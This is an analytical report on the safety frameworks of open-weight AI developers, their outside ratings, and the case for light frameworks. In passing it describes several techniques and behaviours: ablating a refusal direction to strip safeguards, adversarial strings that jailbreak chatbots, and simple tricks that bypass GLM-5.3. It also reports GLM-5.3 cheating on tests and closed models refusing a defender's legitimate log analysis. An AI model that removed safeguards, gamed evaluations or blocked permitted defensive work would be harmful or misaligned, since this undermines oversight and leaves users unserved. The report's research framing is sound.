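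A published framework can also become legally binding, as under California's SB 53, but that law covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses about 55 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, it would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, and it was almost certainly trained on fewer. Even if the law applied, a prosecutor would struggle to find a sentence in NVIDIA's framework that a release could violate.

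NVIDIA's compliance is harder to check than Mistral's or Z.ai's, which is awkward for NVIDIA's defenders. Mistral and Z.ai made a promise with a deadline, and everyone could see when they missed it. NVIDIA did publish a framework, but outsiders can't tell whether it follows the rules in it. NVIDIA could change that with Nemotron 4, which it plans to start releasing in early 2027, by publishing the model's risk category, hazard scores that account for the weights being public, and the name of whoever approved the release.

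## What grades do outside raters give, and what do the grades measure?

Outside raters give open-weight developers low grades. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave Meta a D+ and gave every other open-weight developer it graded a D- or lower. SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, scored Meta's 2025 framework at 21 percent, slightly above the industry median. The grades are a fair guide to what companies have published but a much weaker guide to how they behave. Most of the institute's letter grade is based on matters other than safety frameworks.

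### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. For the July 2026 edition, it graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outside experts test models before release | D | D+ |
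| Current harms | 9 | Results on public safety benchmarks | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether thresholds are concrete and measurable | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Whether the company has a strategy for controlling future AI | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Whether whistleblowers have protection | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | 10 | What position the company takes on AI safety laws | D- | D+ |

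The institute's staff collect model cards, research papers, policies and news reports, and send each company a survey, which had 35 questions in 2026. They then arrange this evidence in grading sheets for a panel of outside experts. The 2026 panel had seven members, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford.

Each expert grades the domains closest to their field and decides how much each indicator should count. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0 and an F 0.

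A company's safety framework therefore determines only a sixth of its final score. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the domain scores behind the letters, and Meta's overall score was

(1.18 + 1.33 + 1.62 + 0.33 + 1.28 + 0.85) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.10.

The 1.62 was for Meta's framework. The institute gave it a D+, worth 1.3, although 1.62 is closer to the 1.7 of a C-, so the institute appears to round scores down. If it did the same in July 2026, Meta's C- for its framework represented a score between 1.7 and 2.0. A perfect A+ in that domain would have raised Meta's overall score from 1.32 to about 1.7, a C-. The framework grade is therefore a better measure of Meta's framework than the overall grade.

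### The grades of open-weight developers

The institute has never graded NVIDIA or Moonshot. Its grades for the other open-weight developers are below, with scores from the second edition onwards.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
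| Alibaba | Not graded | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Some of these changes probably have little to do with the companies' conduct. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, though the company published no safety framework at any point. Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute kept changing its method. Seven experts graded six companies in its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which used 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The next three editions used 33, 35 and 37 indicators, and several members of the panel changed.

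The Future of Life Institute also changed how it treats Chinese companies. In July 2025 it acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric", because it rewarded companies for regulating themselves and publishing documents, which Chinese companies have less reason to do. Starting with the December 2025 edition, it gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, and the reviewers credited Chinese companies for practices the law requires, such as labeling AI-generated content. This could explain part of the rise in Z.ai's and DeepSeek's scores in that edition. In July 2026 the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

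### The panel's reasons

In July 2025 the reviewers criticized Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek for publishing weights, because people can retrain the models to remove their protections. The institute urged Meta to do more research on safeguards that resist tampering. In December it recommended "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights".

In December 2025, reviewers judged that Meta's trigger for safeguards was "set too high". They were assessing Meta's 2025 framework, and may have confused its test for stopping development with its lower test for requiring safeguards. They praised the framework for defining its thresholds by outcomes, which no other company did, and for modeling risks more clearly than most. They faulted it for covering few risks and leaving unclear who could halt development.

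By July 2026 the reviewers had evidence on both Meta's 2025 framework and its April 2026 replacement. They praised Meta's "strong threat modeling" but considered its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They also objected that Meta's thresholds were "undisclosed" and that its board had no power over deployment.

The last complaint is only partly right, because "undisclosed" is too broad a description of the framework. According to the institute's own grading sheets, Meta set numerical tests for some cyber risks and for loss of control, but no performance thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The missing thresholds matter because Meta rated Muse Spark high for those weapons.

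Meta's framework grade rose from D+ to C-, even though the panel criticized the company in the same edition for weakening its promise to pause development. The single grade reflects both the framework's improved coverage and detail and the weakening of the commitment that would have been most burdensome for Meta.

The other four open-weight developers had no published framework to grade. The reviewers gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F in that domain. They gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, partly in credit for having dedicated safety teams and signing voluntary commitments. They also criticized Mistral's leaders for consistently playing down the risks of advanced AI, and Mistral's models for weak results on safety benchmarks.

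### Why did Meta's grade improve?

Meta's overall score rose by 0.22 points between December 2025 and July 2026. The rewritten framework accounts for at most about 0.06 points of that rise, assuming the framework score went from 1.62 to almost 2.0, the most that a C- allows.

Information sharing contributed more. Meta's score there rose from 0.85 to at least 1.3, which added at least 0.07 to the average. Meta had not answered the institute's survey for either 2025 edition but answered it in 2026, and answering is one of the indicators. The reviewers also noticed that Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership.

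Meta's grade for current harms fell for reasons unrelated to its framework. One reviewer called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a jury finding of $375 million, and its sexual companion chatbots were another concern. These are serious matters, but they don't show whether Meta would withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The new D+ is also fragile, because Meta scored 1.32 and the boundary with a D is 1.30. In December 2025, the institute required at least three reviewers for each domain. If one of three reviewers in a domain had marked Meta a full letter lower, its overall score would have fallen by about 0.06 (1 ÷ 3 ÷ 6), and Meta would have kept its D.

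### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI scores only the frameworks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI used 65 criteria, and a company scored zero on any principle that its framework did not mention.

MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) notes that Meta had scored 14 percent a year earlier. Part of this increase could come from a change of method. SaferAI's 2024 ratings covered all of a company's public documents, including model cards and research papers, while the 2025 ratings covered only frameworks. Meta published its first framework between the two sets of ratings.

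Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI used the same 65 criteria to study twelve companies' frameworks. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent. A framework earns 25 percent on a criterion for partial coverage, 50 percent for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100 percent only for exemplary coverage. A firm promise that the company "will" do something earns more than a statement that it "may consider" doing so. The criteria form four dimensions of equal weight.

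The team scored Meta's 2025 framework, which includes the "uniquely enable" test, not the April 2026 version. Parts of the study's latest text still contain figures from earlier versions. One passage puts Meta first in risk analysis with 30 percent, while the tables give it 27 percent, one percentage point behind OpenAI. The following figures are from the latest tables.

| Dimension | Meta | NVIDIA | Median of twelve | Best existing practices combined |
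|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 14% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 14% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 23% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 21% | 16% | 18% | 51% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring framework for each criterion. Anthropic came first overall with 34 percent, Meta came fourth, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 percent.

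Critics have concentrated on Meta's thresholds, which fall under risk analysis. In that category, Meta scored within one point of the most a company could get by copying its peers. By this measure, the whole industry sets thresholds badly, though Meta does better than most. Meta fell much further short in governance. Like most of the companies, it scored zero for having an executive risk officer. It also scored zero for internal audits, in which staff independent of the managers check the managers' work.

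Meta's April 2026 rewrite of its framework could have raised or lowered its score. The new risk director and yearly reviews should help its governance score. But the 2025 framework earned 75 percent on one security criterion for its strict limit on access to critical models, and a joint-highest 50 percent for its commitment to stop development. Meta has since loosened both. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, but Meta's score for the new version is unconfirmed.

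### A high score for a rule that blocks nothing

NVIDIA scored higher than Meta on governance. Its framework describes regular safety drills, interviews with engineers about early signs of danger, and risk teams with the authority to intervene. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 percent for risk culture, the highest score of the twelve, and 75 percent for keeping track of risks.

These practices are worth having, but NVIDIA's framework never forbids a release, however high the risk, and its formula for scoring hazards leaves out how many people would be hurt. Stelling and colleagues still call NVIDIA's scoring system "sophisticated" in discussing how companies prioritize risks.

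The raters acknowledge that results like this arise because they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for defining thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. The percentages therefore don't show whether a model could reach Meta's thresholds. Judging that requires looking at the wording of the thresholds and at test results from actual models.

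The criteria also fit open-weight models imperfectly. Many of the points for risk treatment depend on protecting a model's weights from theft, but encryption protects an open-weight model only until its developer publishes it. Amazon earned 74 percent for its security measures, partly by naming the encryption standards it uses.

Percentages from different raters are not comparable either. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center led from the University of Cambridge, gave Google DeepMind's safety policies 75 percent and Meta's 48 percent before Google DeepMind had published a framework. After Google DeepMind published one, SaferAI gave the company 20 percent.

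### Two readings of the same rewrite

The Future of Life Institute's grades rest partly on SaferAI's work. In July 2025 the institute's panel used SaferAI's analysis to grade frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) announced both organizations' results in the same newsletter. In later editions the institute's panel still did the grading, but the institute kept SaferAI's indicators and in 2026 also drew on its evidence. If both organizations find that Meta's governance is weak, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

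Raters can still disagree, because they value different things. In July 2025 the institute's panel gave the frameworks of Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI 1.5 each. Google DeepMind rewrote its framework that September, and in December the panel raised Google DeepMind's score to 2.45 and Meta's to only 1.62. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for adding manipulation and misalignment to the risks its framework covers.

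Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's scores on several criteria after the same rewrite. The company had replaced specific commitments with phrases such as "if deemed necessary", stopped naming the internal councils that review its decisions, and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind in their final ranking.

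Both readings are reasonable, because a framework that covers more risks in looser language directs a company's attention better but binds it less. SaferAI's emphasis on firm language is more useful for judging whether frameworks constrain developers. SaferAI also publishes a reason for each of the 780 scores in the study, so readers can check them, whereas the institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

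### Does openness explain the low grades?

Closed developers get poor grades too. In July 2026 the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+, followed by a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, which keeps its leading models closed, got an F with a score of 0.65, below Z.ai and Alibaba. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. In SaferAI's study, Meta outscored Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind and xAI.

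In the framework domain, grades differ most clearly between companies that have published a framework and those that have not. The five that had one in July 2026 received grades from D to B-, including a C- for Meta and a D for xAI. The four that had none received a D- or an F. All four publish open weights, so the grades make openness look worse than it would if Mistral or DeepSeek had written even a mediocre framework.

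Openness can directly raise or lower some grades. One indicator covers whether a company prevents users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard for a company that publishes the weights. But in July 2025 the reviewers credited open-weight developers for privacy, because people can run the models on their own computers without sending data to anyone. The institute has also counted the release of weights as support for outside safety research, although two reviewers questioned in December 2025 whether releasing them does more good than harm. Since each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts, nobody outside the panel can calculate whether openness raised or lowered Meta's grade.

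Meta's best grade may have little to do with open weights, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before Meta had published the weights of any Muse model.

### The raters' own positions

The Future of Life Institute has strong views on how companies should develop AI. Its 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training large AI models gathered 30,000 signatures, TIME reported. When the institute released the July 2026 grades, its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

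These views affect what the institute measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another indicator covers lobbying. In December 2025 Meta had the lowest score for information sharing, partly because it had opposed AI safety laws in California, New York and Europe. A reader who thinks those laws were badly designed would not regard Meta's opposition as a safety failure.

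The institute has some protection against bias. Outside experts, including some from universities in several countries, assign the grades, although the institute chooses the experts. The indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI and do not cover lobbying or bans. A strict panel would also tend to mark every company down, which affects the level of the grades more than their order. On existential safety, for example, no company received more than a D+ in July 2026. Meta's rank below OpenAI is therefore better evidence than the poor grades both companies received.

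SaferAI has interests of its own, and a company that follows its advice will naturally do well in its study. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company, which then came third in the study with 24 percent. They also derive their criteria from an earlier proposal for AI risk management whose lead author, Siméon Campos, founded SaferAI and co-wrote the study.

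The proposal, which its authors call an aspirational benchmark, borrows from aviation, nuclear power and finance, where companies have had decades to develop their methods. Meta's score of 21 percent means that it is far from that ideal, not that its framework does a fifth of what is needed to prevent a catastrophe.

### Does a better document mean safer conduct?

Both raters depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The institute assumes that official reports are truthful because it can't verify them. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its 2026 survey, so if one of them tested its models carefully but kept the results private, it could have received much the same grade as a company that did no tests. The low grade would be unfair to the careful company but still useful to the public, which can't tell the two apart.

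The opposite error is more worrying, because a company can write an impressive framework and not follow it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, which it published in August 2025, a month after releasing the model.

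Ratings may encourage some companies to promise more than they will do, since a strong commitment improves the score immediately and a failure to keep it shows up later, if at all. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best framework came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider leaders in AI capability. The researchers suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

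Nobody has yet shown that companies with higher-scoring frameworks behave more safely. Stelling and colleagues treat this as an assumption and recommend further research. Their xAI example suggests a more modest benefit, which is that outsiders can check a company against what it has published. The researchers could tell that xAI had broken its commitment only because the company had written it down, and that it had dropped its thresholds because the draft was public.

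A rater could extend this method to Meta by listing each promise in the framework that applied to a release and checking what the company did. For Muse Spark Open, the list would include the evaluation report that Meta promised at launch, the retraining attacks it tried and the name of the person who approved the release. This check would show more about whether the framework constrained Meta than another grade for its wording would.

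## What is the case for light frameworks?

Defenders of open-weight developers make six main arguments for light safety frameworks, meaning ones with few fixed limits and plenty of room for judgment. Most of these are arguments for publishing weights, and they are good reasons to publish the weights of most models. They are weaker reasons for loose rules on the rare model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because a company could have a strict rule for that model and still publish the others. The most direct argument for light rules is that today's tests are too unreliable to support hard limits.

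### Marginal risk

A release adds little danger if it only gives people what they could already get from a search engine or another model, so many defenders conclude that rules should address marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known version of this argument. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities and nonprofits, and four worked at technology companies, including Meta.

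They propose six steps for judging a risk, and they work through the example of using AI to find flaws in software.

| Step | What the analyst does | Their answer for software flaws in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Name the harm, the likely attackers and their resources | Attackers, from lone hackers to states, automate the search for flaws |
| 2. Existing risk | Describe the danger without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one good flaw |
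| 3. Existing defenses | Describe the protections without open models | Defenders use the same tools, add layers of protection and pay people who report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | Look for evidence of what open models add | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with open models |
| 5. Ease of defense | Ask how well society could adapt | Defenders can use AI to test more code and explain malicious software |
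| 6. Uncertainty | State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and AI does not tilt the balance towards attackers |

The method does not always favor openness. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models clearly add to the harm from fake sexual images of real people, because users can retrain a model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps. Five skipped at least one step entirely. Four of them, including the studies of cyberattacks and biological weapons, had no evidence about marginal risk.

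That is a fair criticism of the studies, but weak evidence of added risk does not show that the added risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, writing that the gaps do not make the earlier analysis wrong. A critic who wants a law against open models should have to show that they add risk. The burden of proof is different for a company about to publish a powerful model, because it has the model, can test it first and cannot take it back.

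The US government adopted a similar approach in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to President Biden by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The agency received 332 public comments and counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater for open models than for closed ones.
- It is greater for large, general-purpose models than for smaller models or technology without AI.
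- Future releases would add to it, beyond the models whose weights are already public.

NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that the government should restrict open weights or that it never should. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, including how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

Independent groups welcomed the report. In *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), the Open Technology Institute, New America's digital rights program, praised the report's account of the benefits to safety, competition and research. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, emphasized the finding that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions. Defenders who cite only that part of the finding omit NTIA's warning that the existence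 of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe.

Some defenders go further and argue that restraint is pointless while rivals release similar models. This argument holds only if attackers can get the rivals' models just as easily and use them just as well, and it gives no company a reason to be the first to release a dangerous model.

More recently, Thinking Machines Lab applied the principle to its open-weight model Inkling. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and retrained the model to look for its worst-case abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It called such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, could make harmful abilities easier to use.

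Low marginal risk is therefore a good reason to publish a model that duplicates what people already have. But marginal risk is a way of measuring danger, and a company can still set a strict limit on it. The limit would need a fixed baseline, since otherwise small increases can accumulate, as in the example of six releases. A developer that published its answers to all six of Kapoor and colleagues' steps before each release would do more than Meta did when it launched Muse Spark Open.

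### Outside scrutiny and safety research

Some safety research requires reading or changing the numbers inside a model, which researchers can't do through a chat window. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found that refusals depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. Erasing the pattern made the models stop refusing dangerous requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

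Researchers have also used open weights to find weaknesses in closed products. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate strings of text that get a chatbot to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and other closed chatbots, whose owners could then start fixing the problem. The tests in *TamperBench* also required access to weights, because the researchers had to retrain the models to see whether the safeguards survived.

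Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments run on them. A researcher with a copy of an open model's weights can repeat an experiment years later.

Open weights also let governments and rivals test a model without its developer's permission. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, assessed Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and found that it was probably better than other open-weight models at resisting attempts to hijack it while it works as an agent. Such tests are especially useful for Z.ai's models because the company had published no safety framework as of June 2026.

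The same research can help attackers. People who want a model without refusals now commonly use the method Arditi and colleagues described, and NTIA warned that experiments on open weights can reveal new ways to attack closed models. Some research also requires more than the weights. For example, researchers need the training data to find out where a model's biases come from, and most open-weight developers keep that data private.

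Critics can also point out that researchers do not need a public release, because a developer can give the weights to vetted researchers only, an option NTIA describes. Independent research would suffer, since the developer could exclude its harshest critics, but the loss would be small if it affected only a few exceptional models. The largest model in Arditi and colleagues' study had 72 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as Muse Spark Open, and the findings were still valuable. The loss would be greater for research on problems that appear only in the most capable models, such as models recognizing when they are being tested.

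The argument from scrutiny thus supports publishing most weights, but it also supports demanding more from frameworks. A company that values outside scrutiny has little reason to object to publishing its full evaluation report before it releases the weights, while criticism could still change the decision to release them.

### Cyber defense

The best evidence that openness helps defenders comes from an attack in July 2026, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried closed models, which blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

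The staff switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines. They finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days, without sending the stolen passwords and keys in the log outside the company. The attackers' agents ran on OpenAI's models, so closed weights had not prevented the attack. The safeguards on closed models had also slowed the staff's response.

Zuckerberg cited the case in his August essay as an example of companies relying on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". But Hugging Face describes using the model to investigate the attack, not to repair the flaws. It also wrote that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other organizations to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

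Open models had become good enough for such work by the summer. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run. Cisco published Antares, a set of small open-weight models that an organization can run on its own machines to look for flaws in its code. Cisco claims that they outperform much larger closed models and are faster and far cheaper (Constantin, *Cisco's tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini*, 2026).

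Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more powerful. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported that it had used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old. It rated 1,097 as medium to high severity. This is a large measured benefit, but it did not depend on open weights, because Z.ai did the work with its own model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August the company gave access only to selected security partners. By mid-September, anyone could download the weights.

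Closed developers argue that restricted access helps defenders more than open release does. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had a similar model. In the researchers' tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a program that offers defenders $1 billion in credits to use the company's models, without publishing any weights.

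The totals from Anthropic and Z.ai count flaws found rather than flaws fixed, and an open model is most useful to an attacker after a flaw is found and before it is fixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave such fixes to GLM-5.3. The model worked out which flaws they repaired and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, it produced a web page that could read the files of anyone who opened the page in Firefox.

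This experiment weakens two of the answers that Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024. It is direct evidence of what an open model could do for criminals, although it is not a case of criminals using one. Also, once a model's weights are public, defenders no longer have better access to it than attackers do.

Real harm has been harder to find. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and longtime defender of open models, claimed in the fall that an open release of Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". By then the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month without much visible damage. After a wave of critical flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert largely stood by it but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert points out that an attack like the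 one on Firefox takes several more steps after someone finds the flaw, including getting people to visit the page.

Lambert's check is more useful than most predictions in this debate because it could have failed. But two months is a short time, and the October disclosures are ambiguous evidence, since successful defenders would also find more flaws.

Defenders get some warning before a dangerous ability appears in open models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in July that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Half a year is enough for a large software company to fix many flaws, but perhaps not for a hospital with old equipment. Defenders get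 this warning only because the developers of the leading models have kept their weights private.

The evidence supports giving defenders access to strong open models, ideally before everyone else gets them. A light framework would leave that early access to the company's judgment. Z.ai gave defenders early access without a published framework, but nothing obliged the company to do so, and the early access lasted about a month at most.

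The argument is also much weaker for biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine takes months or years to develop, produce and distribute. Meta rated the original Muse Spark high for chemical and biological weapons, not for cyberattacks.

### Concentration of power

Zuckerberg makes the argument about power most fully in his essay for Meta. He imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, trials would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he argues, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but universal access would make every system more secure. He concludes that the most dangerous course would be for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

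People with nothing to gain from Meta's success share part of this view. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick agrees with nearly everything Zuckerberg says about open models, and notes that the digital rights group Fight for the Future also backs Zuckerberg on openness. But Masnick does not trust Meta to deliver openness. He observes that Zuckerberg became concerned about concentrated power around the time Meta lost the kind of power that mattered most.

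Kapoor and colleagues make a more modest case, that the developer of a closed model alone decides what model behavior is acceptable, whereas people who have an open model's weights can make different choices. They also warn that if many services depend on the same model, one flaw can affect all of them. Customized open models could reduce that danger.

But having the weights does not give people the computers they need to run them. Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Kapoor and colleagues likewise expect open models to do little to reduce concentration among suppliers of chips and computing power. Zuckerberg's plan for reaching billions of people relies mainly on free services, with an auction for those who want to pay for more computing. That would spread the use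 of AI widely but leave Meta in control of the main service.

The courtroom comparison is also misleading for some dangers, because lawyers take turns, while someone who releases a pathogen does not have to wait for a reply. Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge. Those controls would help, but past attacks may have been rare partly because they required so much skill, and a capable model might lower that barrier.

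Two passages in the essay also weaken its conclusion. Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of their models so that it can protect critical systems before the public gets access. This makes sense only if defenders need a head start, which equal access would not give them. He accepts that a self-improving AI system could in theory command more effective computing power than everyone else combined. If that happened, millions of people with weaker models could not keep it in check.

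Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute rejects the whole approach. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path is one of "human replacement and disempowerment", and he wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. Aguirre and Zuckerberg agree that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be dangerous but disagree about whether more copies would make people safer.

Unlike most arguments for openness, the argument about power applies to exceptional models. If a developer withholds its most powerful model yet, only that developer can use it. A strict rule on release could therefore concentrate power in the developer's hands, where Zuckerberg most fears it.

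The natural remedy for a developer's monopoly on such a model, however, is a strict rule on building and using it inside the company. Publishing the model would end the monopoly by giving everyone the same abilities, including people planning a biological attack. Meta keeps the weights of Muse Wonder private, and in April 2026 it left itself room to continue developing critical models. If we accept Zuckerberg's argument, it is a reason for Meta to tighten its rules on development.

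### The burden on small developers and academics

Defenders also say that strict rules would protect the largest closed companies from competition. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in July that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He cited a developer's claim that the open model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security flaws that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. The claim is one user's account, not a controlled test, but it is consistent with what happened at Hugging Face.

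The same threshold does burden an open-weight developer more, but that is because the developer has fewer ways to control the risk. The defenders have a stronger complaint if a rule treats closed models as safe merely because they are closed. Kapoor and colleagues warn against this because users often get past closed models' safeguards too.

The argument that strict rules burden small developers has little bearing on the frameworks of companies like Meta, because a company's own framework binds only that company. If Meta adopted strict rules, universities would have no extra paperwork. The burden becomes a serious objection only when a government makes similar rules compulsory for everyone.

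Even then, a law can exempt most of them, as California's SB 53 does with its limit of 10^26 operations. Suppose an advanced AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching the limit would take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

or about $140 million. By comparison, Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's entire Llama 2 family would cost about $6 million at 2024 prices. Few academic laboratories could come near the limit by accident.

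A rule based on a model's abilities would catch a small model with a dangerous specialty, such as designing pathogens, that a compute threshold would miss. A university might well build such a model and be unable to pay for the tests the rule would require. This is the best case for the burden argument, but it supports helping the university pay for testing rather than relaxing the requirement, because the danger of publishing the model does not depend on the developer's budget.

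### Unreliable tests

The remaining argument applies to the frameworks themselves. A company that sets a fixed limit needs a reliable way to test whether a model has reached it, and the available tests are poor. Meta used this argument when it declined to set figures for uplift.

In a recent example, the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability and found that the model succeeded at some multi-stage attacks. But in separate tests, the model broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A rule that counted only correct answers would have credited the model with skills it had not shown.

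Another weakness NTIA pointed out is that researchers mostly study models that are already public, and those studies provide little information about what the next model will do. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after someone has released the dangerous model.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem with bad tests. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test classifies both dangerous and safe models correctly 80 percent of the time.

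| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Test blocks release | 4 | 19 |
| Test allows release | 1 | 76 |

A hard limit would block 23 models, 19 of them safe. This is a strong point for defenders of light frameworks, because most of the affected companies would lose a useful release with no gain in safety. But the limit would also block four of the five dangerous models, and without it all five would be released.

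Wrongly blocking a safe model is also easier to correct than releasing a dangerous one, because a company can retest a blocked model and publish it later but can't recall one it has published. A second, independent test of the same quality on the 23 blocked models would clear about 15 of the 19 safe ones, though it would also wrongly clear about one of the four dangerous ones.

Unreliable tests are therefore a good reason not to let a single score decide everything, and to let experts hold back a model that passes. They are a weaker reason to let executives release a model that fails, because releasing the weights is irreversible, and a company gains more by waiting when less is known about the model.

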